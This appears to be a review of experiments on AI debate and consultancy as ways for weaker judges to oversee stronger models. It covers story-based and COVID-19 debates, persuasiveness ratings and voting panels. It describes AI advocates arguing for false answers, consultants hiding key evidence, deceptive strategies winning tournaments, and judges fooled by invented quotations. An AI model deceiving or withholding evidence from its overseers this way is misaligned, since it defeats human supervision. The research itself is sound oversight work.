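The first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read whole stories and argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three short excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could see both arguments, the excerpts and the entire story. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text.

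On the largest group of questions, judges scored 68 per cent with only the story, 73 per cent with the story and the excerpts, and 72 per cent with the arguments as well. The excerpts raised scores, but adding the arguments did not raise them further. A slightly longer time limit would probably not have changed this. In pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, people who saw the arguments did about equally well, though even two minutes is far too short to read a whole story. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

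The failure may have occurred because the two arguments didn't answer each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. They kept the better half of a group of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per verdict, again with the story available. Judges chose the correct answer 72.2 per cent of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8 per cent with excerpts alone, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the payment rules made abstaining the better choice for judges who were less than 75 per cent sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13 per cent of the time with or without the arguments.

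In both experiments, judges in the comparison group already had the passages that each side considered its best evidence, and they could look around the story for more. The results show that arguments add little to well-chosen evidence in this task, but they leave open whether debate helps someone who has no evidence.

### Taking the story away

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not read the story and saw only what the advocates wrote and the short passages they chose to reveal. Software marked these passages as genuine. Most of the human advocates were students on New York University's debating team, and GPT-4 also served as an advocate. The judges, all human, could question the advocates and decided for themselves when to stop.

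| Advocates | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Skilled humans | 84% | 74% |

With human advocates, debate beat consultancy by 10 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 advocates, there was no real difference.

The table also suggests that better advocates make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, as supporters of debate hope. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy and judges remained suspicious even when it was honest. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In debates, 35 per cent of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared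 with 3 per cent for the humans.

This trend is only suggestive, because the differences between GPT-4 and the human advocates are not statistically significant. Consultancies also began about four months after the debates did, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

Consultancies also took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for human debates. The researchers' scoring rule gives −1 for even odds. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored higher by giving even odds without hearing any arguments. Much of their shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds, but they also tended to be overconfident.

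### 88 per cent

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result in this line of work, this time with AI systems as the debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Each wrote at most 150 words per round, for a maximum of 900 words per debate. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge had the same amount to read. The debaters were told to present their case in the first round, attack their opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third.

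| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60 per cent comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is less exact than it looks. Debate's lead over consultancy is more certain, and it also appeared in every earlier batch of questions where Khan's group compared the two. In those batches, human accuracy in debates ranged from 86 to 92 per cent.

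For comparison, people who could read the story without a time limit scored 89 per cent on the hard questions in QuALITY. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so readers would probably score above 89 per cent on their set. Judges who saw only a debate still came close to the readers' accuracy.

The 88 per cent describes a trained panel without its weakest members, not a random sample of the public. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a company that supplies vetted workers, paid them $35 an hour and had them practise on easier questions with the answers shown. They then cut the group to 21. To avoid using the answers to the hard questions, they removed people who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their verdicts badly. This ranked people much as their accuracy would have. However, the remaining judges got no feedback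 during the main experiment, which is closer to real supervision than the immediate feedback that Michael's judges received.

Judges in debates also had a fairly good sense of when their verdicts were right. If they had discarded every verdict given with less than 75 per cent confidence, they would have kept 65 per cent of the questions and been right on 94 per cent of those. Pooling several judges' verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 per cent. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling may have compensated for the debaters' mistakes as much as the judges'. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

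Both groups of researchers went back over the wrong verdicts and recorded what had contributed to each. A single verdict could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: the honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Debate: the judge missed something | 38% | 25% |
| Consultancy: the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence | 52% | 74% |

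More capable debaters should make the first of these errors less often, and more capable consultants should get better at concealing evidence. This is a reason to expect debate to work better and consultancy to work worse as AI improves, but dishonest debaters will improve too. Michael and colleagues point out that accuracy may be high partly because nobody has found good dishonest strategies yet.

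### Measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues tested this expectation directly by making the advocates more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a record of wins and losses into a score for each player. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates. For a debater rated 100 points above its opponent, the exponent is −0.25 and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so it should win 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, of the time. A 200-point lead gives 76 per cent. Each debater argues both sides of every question, so nobody gains from drawing the easier answers. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing which answers are true, so developers could use them on questions that nobody can yet answer.

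The researchers entered 20 debaters, built from four AI models, in a tournament. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write as many as 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which like the judge hadn't seen the story, picked the most convincing one. Sometimes they also had the debater revise its argument after criticism.

When the answers are known, each debater can have two ratings, $E_C$ for arguing the correct answer and $E_I$ for arguing the incorrect one. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

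$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_I-E_C)/400}}$$

Making a model more persuasive helps the judge as long as it helps the correct side more than the incorrect one. Suppose a model has a rating of 50 when it argues for correct answers and −50 when it argues for incorrect ones. With that gap of 100 points, judges of its debates are right 64 per cent of the time. Its developers then make it more persuasive, and the ratings rise to 250 and 50. The model is now better at defending incorrect answers, but the gap has doubled to 200 points, so judges are right 76 per cent of the time.

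In Khan's tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the bigger its advantage when it argued for the correct answer, and the more accurate the verdicts when it debated a copy of itself.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If a consultant convinces the judge in a share $a$ of sessions when it argues for the correct answer and a share $f$ when it argues for an incorrect one, the judge's accuracy is $(1+a-f)/2$. If $a$ rises from 85 to 90 per cent and $f$ from 45 to 65 per cent, the consultant is more persuasive in both roles, but the judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 62.5 per cent. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers because of how developers train them, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improves their arguments for incorrect ones. In a debate, an opponent who has read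 the story can answer a more persuasive false argument by quoting the passage that contradicts it, whereas in a consultancy the judge has to guess that such a passage exists and ask for it.

### Does this hold for human judges?

The opposite trends for debate and consultancy appeared in tests with AI judges. With human judges, Khan's group tried only two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Verdicts were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend for debate. But human judges' results were very similar for the two debaters, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. This suggests that people and AI judges are probably persuaded by somewhat different things, which matters if developers plan to improve debaters using AI judges and then have people judge the debates.

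Later experiments with AI judges mostly support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on questions about hidden texts, but the pattern was less clear on other questions. Picking the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive without clearly improving accuracy. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues had a small model debate QuALITY questions using strategies that evolved over 20 generations. Strategies with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89, but the test had only ten questions, and the strategies included a deliberately inept family, which probably strengthened the correlation. In one run, the family of deceptive strategies ended with the highest ratings. Training a model to win is a stronger form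 of pressure than choosing among its drafts, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training also made AI judges more accurate.

### What the quotation checker does

The debaters in Khan's experiment could mark passages as quotations from the story. A program compared each one with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Judges saw exact matches in green and the rest in yellow, and were told to trust only the green ones. Of the 16 judges who replied to a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

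Without the checker, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different plot, and the judge would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where advocates can show verified evidence. They also tested the checker's importance with AI judges, who were least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote.

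This resembles the finding by Parrish and colleagues two years earlier that excerpts helped people but arguments didn't. It also helps reconcile the early failures with the later successes. Parrish's comparison group already had excerpts chosen by both sides, so only the arguments could make a difference. Khan's unaided judges had neither quotations nor arguments, so the rise in accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent reflects the combined effect of both. Khan's human experiments didn't include a group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so we don't know how much the arguments contributed.

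The checker can't fully explain debate's advantage, because consultants used it too and their judges scored 10 points lower. The amount of evidence doesn't explain the difference either. In Michael's experiment, human consultants revealed an average of 5.8 per cent of the story and human debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet the debates led to better verdicts. In a consultancy, nobody looks for the passages that the consultant would prefer to leave out. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from having opponents choose the evidence, whether or not their reasoning persuades the judge.

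A green quotation shows only that the words appear in the story. The advocate can still take them out of context, as Wen's trained model did with real passages, and the judge then depends on the opponent to supply the missing context. The colours also help only if judges pay attention to them. Khan's AI judges believed invented quotations as readily as real ones until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

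Checking a quotation from one short story is also much easier than checking most of the evidence that experts use. Khan and colleagues suggest that advocates might use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. But a scientific dispute can draw on thousands of papers, some of them wrong, so confirming that a quotation matches a published paper doesn't show that the paper is right. A model may also make correct claims that it can't trace to any source.

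### Is a hidden story a real expertise gap?

The main objection to these experiments is that their judges lacked information but not ability. Anyone who reads the decisive passage in a science fiction story can understand it, but a person judging a dispute over a mathematical proof might read every line and still not know who is right. Kenton and colleagues argue that future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and other skills as well as in what they have read, so experiments should also test gaps in those skills.

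Researchers tested debate on nine sets of questions. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, debated, and AI models of varying strength judged. On the three sets with a hidden text, including QuALITY, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with a debate than when answering unaided. Judges who received the text did better still. On five sets with no hidden text, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy throughout, but that is an easier test than beating unaided judges.

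Khan's group had run into the same problem before settling on QuALITY. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, with nothing hidden from the judge, and did worse on nine of them than it could on its own. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4 debaters either. This was partly because models assigned a wrong answer in mathematics often couldn't make a plausible case for it and conceded. Stories are easier to argue about because they contain passages that seem to support either side. This makes QuALITY a good place to study debate, but the best results come from a task that researchers chose after debate had failed on others.

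The AI judges may partly explain Kenton's results. Developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging would help. They also tested open debate, in which one AI chooses the answer it believes and an opponent argues for the other. Judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the first AI had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. This didn't raise overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, but it matters for oversight, which is meant to catch the wrong choices.

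*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate works if no information is hidden from the judge. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second AI, the critic, decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic. Judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised these scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two.

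Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did some checking of its own in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent and began summarising what each side had said instead. Further rounds of argument added nothing in any pairing, so a single independent criticism worked as well as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they interpret some of the gains on QuALITY as coming from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

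If the second condition also applies to people, it is a serious obstacle for lay judges. Someone who can't read code can't check an objection to it, and can only treat the objection as more testimony. A good opponent may get around this by reducing the dispute to something simpler, like the single number in the example about counting primes, but the judge still has to be able to check it.

Supporters of the hidden-text experiments can reply that supervisors will often lack information as well as skill. Nobody can read every document behind an AI system's recommendation, and Michael's judges reached 84 per cent accuracy after seeing a small fraction of the story. Most of the evidence against debate without a hidden text comes from AI judges, and people may respond differently. When Carro and colleagues gave human judges debates about unfamiliar science with no hidden text, the judges' accuracy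 rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

The stories were also easier to judge because they were obscure fiction, so judges had no opinions to overcome. In 91 per cent of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge started out between 45 and 55 per cent confident in each answer.

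## Debates before judges with strong prior beliefs

People judging a dispute about vaccines or masks usually have an opinion already, and may favour whichever advocate shares it. Rahman and colleagues tested debate under these conditions by asking people with known views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease.

The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and picked 68 who had given clear and consistent answers. Half had mainstream views. The other half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, and they were much more specific than these views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A firm believer in masks might reject that claim, while a sceptic might accept it for the wrong reasons. This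 probably helps explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start.

In each session, which took about 11 minutes, the judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then gave both again. The judge had to write a comment or question in every round. The researchers gave the advocates web sources, including misinformation so that the false side had material to cite. Judges couldn't open these sources, and unlike in the story debates, no program checked the quotations.

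| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All (448 sessions of each kind) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After the arguments, judges were 10 points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. The difference was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The overall and mainstream differences were statistically significant. The difference among sceptics was not (p = 0.2), and more than half of it was present before anyone had heard an argument. The rise in accuracy during debates was also significant. Rahman and colleagues report that the small fall during consultancies was significant, but it comes from 85 harmful reversals and 79 beneficial ones, and chance could easily produce a gap of six.

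Judges were overconfident in both procedures, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure. Debate still had a much better Brier score than consultancy. Both scores probably make the judges look slightly worse than they were, because some judges rated their confidence in their own verdict below 40 per cent. On a true-or-false question, anyone who meant that as a probability would have switched to the other answer. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20 per cent in consultancies and 10 per cent in debates.

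### What the second advocate does

Debate outperformed consultancy almost entirely because it led fewer judges to abandon correct verdicts. Mainstream judges switched from a correct verdict to an incorrect one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. For both groups together, the published figures imply that 15 per cent of judges who began with the correct answer ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 31 per cent after a consultancy. Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often, 45 per cent of the time in debates and 46 per cent in consultancies.

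The equal correction rates are surprising at first, because every mistaken judge in a debate heard the case for the truth, while only about half of those in a consultancy did. But an unopposed advocate for the truth was much more persuasive than one with an opponent. The consultant's record when it argued against the judge's first verdict can be set beside the record of debates:

| | Consultant argued against the judge's verdict | Debate |
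|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, won over by the true case | 74.7% | 45% |
| Began right, won over by the false case | 50.7% | 15% |
| Truth advantage | 24 points | 30 points |

Adding an opponent cut the success of true cases by about 40 per cent and of false cases by about 70 per cent. If the opponent had simply made judges distrust everything, as opposing experts sometimes do with mock jurors, both should have fallen by similar proportions.

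The truth advantage rose by only six points, yet accuracy fell slightly in one column and rose in the other. What matters for accuracy is the ratio of the two persuasion rates. Suppose a share $s$ of judges begin right, true cases win over a share $t$ of those who began wrong, and false cases win over a share $f$ of those who began right. Accuracy then rises only if

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

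In both columns, about 1.7 judges began right for every one who began wrong, so true cases had to be at least 1.7 times as persuasive as false ones for arguments to help judges overall. They were 1.5 times as persuasive with a lone consultant and three times as persuasive in debates. The larger the share of judges who start out right, the higher this ratio has to be.

A likely reason for the protection is that one advocate in a debate always supplies evidence for the judge's first verdict, so the judge doesn't have to think of objections to the other side alone. Two AI models classified the arguments, and both detected conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of debates, compared with 43 to 56 per cent of consultancies. They agreed that an advocate had pointed out a contradiction or fallacy in only 7 or 8 per cent of debates. These results fit the idea that debate helped judges mostly by giving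 them evidence on the other side, and that judges didn't often need to follow an attack on someone's reasoning.

The true side may also have had better material. Reliable sources were easy to find, while finding misinformation often required searching untrustworthy websites specifically. This imbalance is realistic for COVID-19, where most published evidence supports the truth, but on a newer question an AI advocate could have equally impressive sources for either answer.

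In a debate, a mistaken judge also hears an advocate defend the mistaken view. Among judges who were at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong verdict, 33 per cent switched to the correct one after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but it gives no sign that debate is better at correcting strongly held mistakes, which is what one would most want it to do for biased judges. Debate did protect confident judges who were right, of whom only 13 per cent switched to a wrong verdict, compared with 27 per cent in consultancies.

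### Why the sceptics did better with one adviser

Sceptical judges gained 7 points from debates and 5 from consultancies. Debate did about as much for them as it did for mainstream judges, so the contrast between the groups comes from the consultancies, where mainstream judges did badly:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up agreeing with a correct consultant | 86% | 82% |
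| Ended up agreeing with an incorrect consultant | 71% | 53% |

The sceptics were nearly as willing as mainstream judges to accept a true case but much better at rejecting a false one. When an incorrect consultant argued against a correct first verdict, it persuaded 61 per cent of mainstream judges and 39 per cent of sceptics. When an incorrect consultant agreed with a judge's mistaken first verdict, sceptics still abandoned the mistake in 13 of 47 sessions, compared with 4 of 43 for mainstream judges. Because the sceptics already rejected many false cases by themselves, an opponent could help them less.

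The difference between the groups may be due to chance. With only 34 people in each group, a few unusually gullible or careful judges could produce much of it. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the effect of debate depended on a judge's prior beliefs, using a model that allowed for differences between individual judges, and found no significant result (p = 0.13). If the difference is real, part of the reason may be that people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI. But general distrust should also have made them reject correct consultants more often, and it barely did. Perhaps they had spent more time reading disputes about COVID-19 and recognised some of the weaker arguments. Neither explanation has been tested.

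Verdicts may also understate how much debate helped the sceptics. A judge who goes from 80 per cent sure of a wrong answer to 55 per cent sure has moved towards the truth, but the verdict stays the same. With such shifts counted, sceptics moved towards the truth in 60 per cent of debates and 50 per cent of consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.03).

### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the claims. In one version, they gave GPT-4o a persona copied from one of the human judges, with that judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

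| Judge | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, which the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, which the debaters knew | 78.5% |

The persona instructions somehow added 7 to 9 points. GPT-4o's training probably included a good deal about COVID-19, and the model doesn't get bored or attached to an opinion, but this was equally true without a persona, when it did no better than people. Rahman and colleagues suggest that human-like personas make the model better at assessing controversial arguments, which mostly restates the result. A model asked only to judge a debate may grade the two performances, while one asked to be a particular person with beliefs about vaccines may draw more on information about vaccines from its training. Adding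 the persona may also have changed the instructions in ways unrelated to imitating a person. Testing the same model with a random persona, or one with no opinions about COVID-19, would help to separate these explanations.

The AI judges did not do better by reasoning like the people they were imitating. Personas did bring GPT-4o closer to people in consultancies, where agreement rose from 52 to 65 per cent. In debates, however, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66 per cent of the time with personas and 68 per cent without them. Two judges who are right 77 and 70 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree in about 61 per cent of cases, so the personas reproduced few of the people's mistakes. A developer who used persona-based judges to predict how real people would respond to a debate would therefore be too optimistic.

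These judges also had about the same expertise as the debaters, because both were GPT-4o. Their accuracy is evidence that AI judges might be useful on familiar subjects, but we can learn little from it about whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger system.

### How far to trust the comparison

The most serious weakness is that the judges in the two procedures were not the same group. All 68 people did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then they had also practised on six or seven claims each. Better judges with more experience might have done better in a second round of consultancies too. Their first verdicts, given before the arguments started, were only about two points more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies. This suggests they didn't know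 much more about COVID-19, but it doesn't show whether they were better at weighing arguments.

The results from the AI judges partly address this objection. These judges had no practice effects and were not selected for thoughtfulness, yet every type was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 points in Qwen's case. This makes it less likely that selection and practice explain the whole difference among people. Measuring how much of the 10-point difference they explain would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to debate or consultancy.

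Repeated judgements are a smaller problem. Each person in the debate phase judged about nine debates, and nine verdicts from one person tell us less than nine verdicts from different people. If $n$ verdicts come from people who each give $m$ of them, and the correlation between one person's results is $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.1, the 448 debates are worth about 250. The test that Rahman and colleagues used for harmful reversals treated every session as independent, so it overstates the certainty, but a correlation of that size would leave both that result and the overall 10-point lead significant. The same claims also came up repeatedly, which reduces the certainty a little further.

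Even at face value, the gain was modest. Out of every 100 judges in a debate, about 37 started with the wrong answer. About 17 of them switched to the right one, but 10 other judges switched to the wrong one, so 30 were wrong after 11 minutes of argument. The story debates had much better results, but their judges could rely on verified quotations and had no opinions to defend. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer and more persuasive models.

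True-or-false claims also guarantee that one of the two advocates is right, whereas in real supervision both can be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this using AI judges and AI debaters, with each debater proposing a solution to a programming problem. When both solutions were wrong, judges in one set of tests gave the correct verdict 11 per cent of the time after a debate and 62 per cent after a consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judges saw two confident sides answering each other's objections and concluded that one must be right. Human judges might well make the same mistake.

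Finally, these judges had lived through years of public argument about masks and vaccines. They may have heard many of the advocates' points before, so a debate had less to teach them, but they also had some basis for recognising a bad argument. In the conference version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change, another familiar controversy, and report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects. Carro and colleagues chose scientific claims that their judges were unlikely to have heard argued before.

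## Debates and voting panels on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues had members of the public judge debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. Their paper was released in October 2026 and accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers wrote ten questions about each development, with one true and one false answer per question. Both advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. There was no hidden text and no quotation checker. Participants agreed not to look anything up. About 690 people took part. The researchers removed those who rushed or failed an attention check, and a few others at random to balance the groups, which left 507. Each person judged only one case, so nobody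 improved with practice.

### A question about supersonic airliners

Participants first chose between two general statements. In one example, the choices were that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have never managed to do so reliably. Participants then answered a narrower question about American policy in the 1970s and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The answer marked as true was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The answer marked as false was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably prefer the second answer. About two-thirds of the time, people's narrower answers matched their general beliefs.

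They then read a debate. The advocate for the true answer pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and to the American ban of 1973. The opposing advocate insisted that the technology had never worked and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The opponent had to take this line because Carro and colleagues required each advocate to argue from the general statement that went with its answer. They feared the two advocates would otherwise come to agree. The rule made the false case easy to reject for anyone who remembered Concorde. An advocate free to choose its own argument could have admitted that Concorde flew and talked about the research programme instead.

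That would have been a strong case, because the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971. The true answer is also slightly imprecise, since the ban came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Another statement they counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A specialist might dispute this if "organ" means something a surgeon could transplant. Some verdicts counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable. This probably doesn't explain the gains from debate, since the researchers used the same answers to mark people before and after it, but it makes the exact percentages less meaningful.

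### One judge at a time

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after the arguments | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Beneficial reversals, among those who began wrong | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Harmful reversals, among those who began right | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain in debates was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small fall in consultancies was not. The reversals resemble those that Rahman and colleagues found with COVID-19. A lone consultant corrected mistakes about as often as a debate did, but it also persuaded 44 per cent of the people who began with the right answer to abandon it, compared with 11 per cent in debates. The consultancy judges, unlike the debate judges, could question their adviser, and they came away more confident but no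 more accurate.

After a debate, judges were right in only 57.6 per cent of cases, which isn't clearly better than chance with only 92 people. The 16-point gain is also partly due to an unusually low starting score.

Another 232 people in the paper read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Before the discussion began, 127 of them went from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, and the other 105 went from 50.5 to 54.3. Overall, the 324 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about went from 48 to 59 per cent, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate here than sixteen, and it is close to the seven-point gain in the COVID-19 debates.

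Among the 92, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent for people who began with the mistaken general belief, and from 62 to 70 per cent for those who began with the correct one. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. The first group gained more because it had more wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected wrong answers at about the same rate in both groups, 13 of 36 in the first and 6 of 18 in the second. More than half of the first group were still wrong at the end.

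A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. After reading about the American ban, for instance, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learned carried over to related questions. It may have, but the score was not significantly above chance, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Comparing the score with the same people's earlier 50.6 per cent doesn't help much either, because that earlier score was for the debated question.

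These results are encouraging because most earlier evidence for debate with human judges came from debates about texts the judges couldn't see. But the questions were simple. A judge who accepts that Concorde flew passengers already has most of the answer and doesn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning, as they would in a dispute over a proof.

### Three votes instead of one

If one judge is wrong 40 per cent of the time, an obvious remedy is to use several. Carro and colleagues tested this by taking people who had read the same debate, sorting them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and working out how each group would have voted.

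| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% (31 of 72) | 62.5% (45 of 72) |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 of 72) | 65.3% (47 of 72) |

Under the weighted rule, the judges' reported confidence is added up for each answer, and the answer with the higher total wins. Suppose two judges decide that the United States only funded research, with confidence of 45 and 40, and a third correctly decides that it banned the flights, with confidence of 90. The wrong answer would win a simple majority vote by two to one, but the right answer wins the weighted vote by 90 to 85. If the two mistaken judges had each reported 50, the wrong answer would have won the weighted vote too, by 100 to 90.

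When votes are weighted by confidence, a lone dissenter on a panel of three wins only by being more confident than the other two combined. This can't happen often when the average confidence is 68, as it was after these debates. Weighting produced only two more correct groups than simple majority voting, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding up raw confidence is also crude, because on a question with two answers, someone who reports 50 may be guessing but still adds 50 to one side.

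The gain was about 19 points under both rules, the largest in the human experiments. Most of it came from reading the debate rather than from voting. Voting also made the groups start out less accurate than their individual members, because a majority of three tends to be right less often than one person when each is right slightly less than half the time.

To see what voting adds, we need to compare the groups with individuals who had also read a debate. In the pool that Carro and colleagues used to study confidence, 61.3 per cent of individual verdicts were right. Suppose three such judges make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so with $p = 0.613$ its accuracy is

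$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.230 + 0.436 \approx 0.67$$

Independent voting would thus add a little over five points. The actual groups scored 62.5 per cent, which suggests a gain of only about one point, but this comparison is rough because the groups also included people from the less accurate set of 105. If the voters were individually right 59 per cent of the time, the rate for all 324 debate readers, independence would predict about 63 per cent, very close to the actual score. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and sorting the same people into different groups could also have changed the score somewhat. So the experiment doesn't establish how much more accurate three votes are than one.

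### Judges who read the same debate

The calculation applies Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) to a small group. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Jury theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call such results the technical core of arguments for the "wisdom of crowds". On this theory, an AI developer could make up for weak judges by hiring enough of them.

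People who read the same debate won't err independently, and neither will a judge and jury who hear the same witnesses. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't add evidence, because they all see the same hair. In their model, a larger jury interprets the evidence better, but its accuracy can't exceed the chance that the evidence points to the right verdict.

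For a debate, the evidence is the transcript. Let $q$ be the chance that an ideal reader of the transcript would choose the true answer, and $c$ the chance that an ordinary judge reads it as the ideal reader would. The judge is right either by reading a good transcript well or by misreading a misleading one, so

$$\text{accuracy} = qc + (1-q)(1-c)$$

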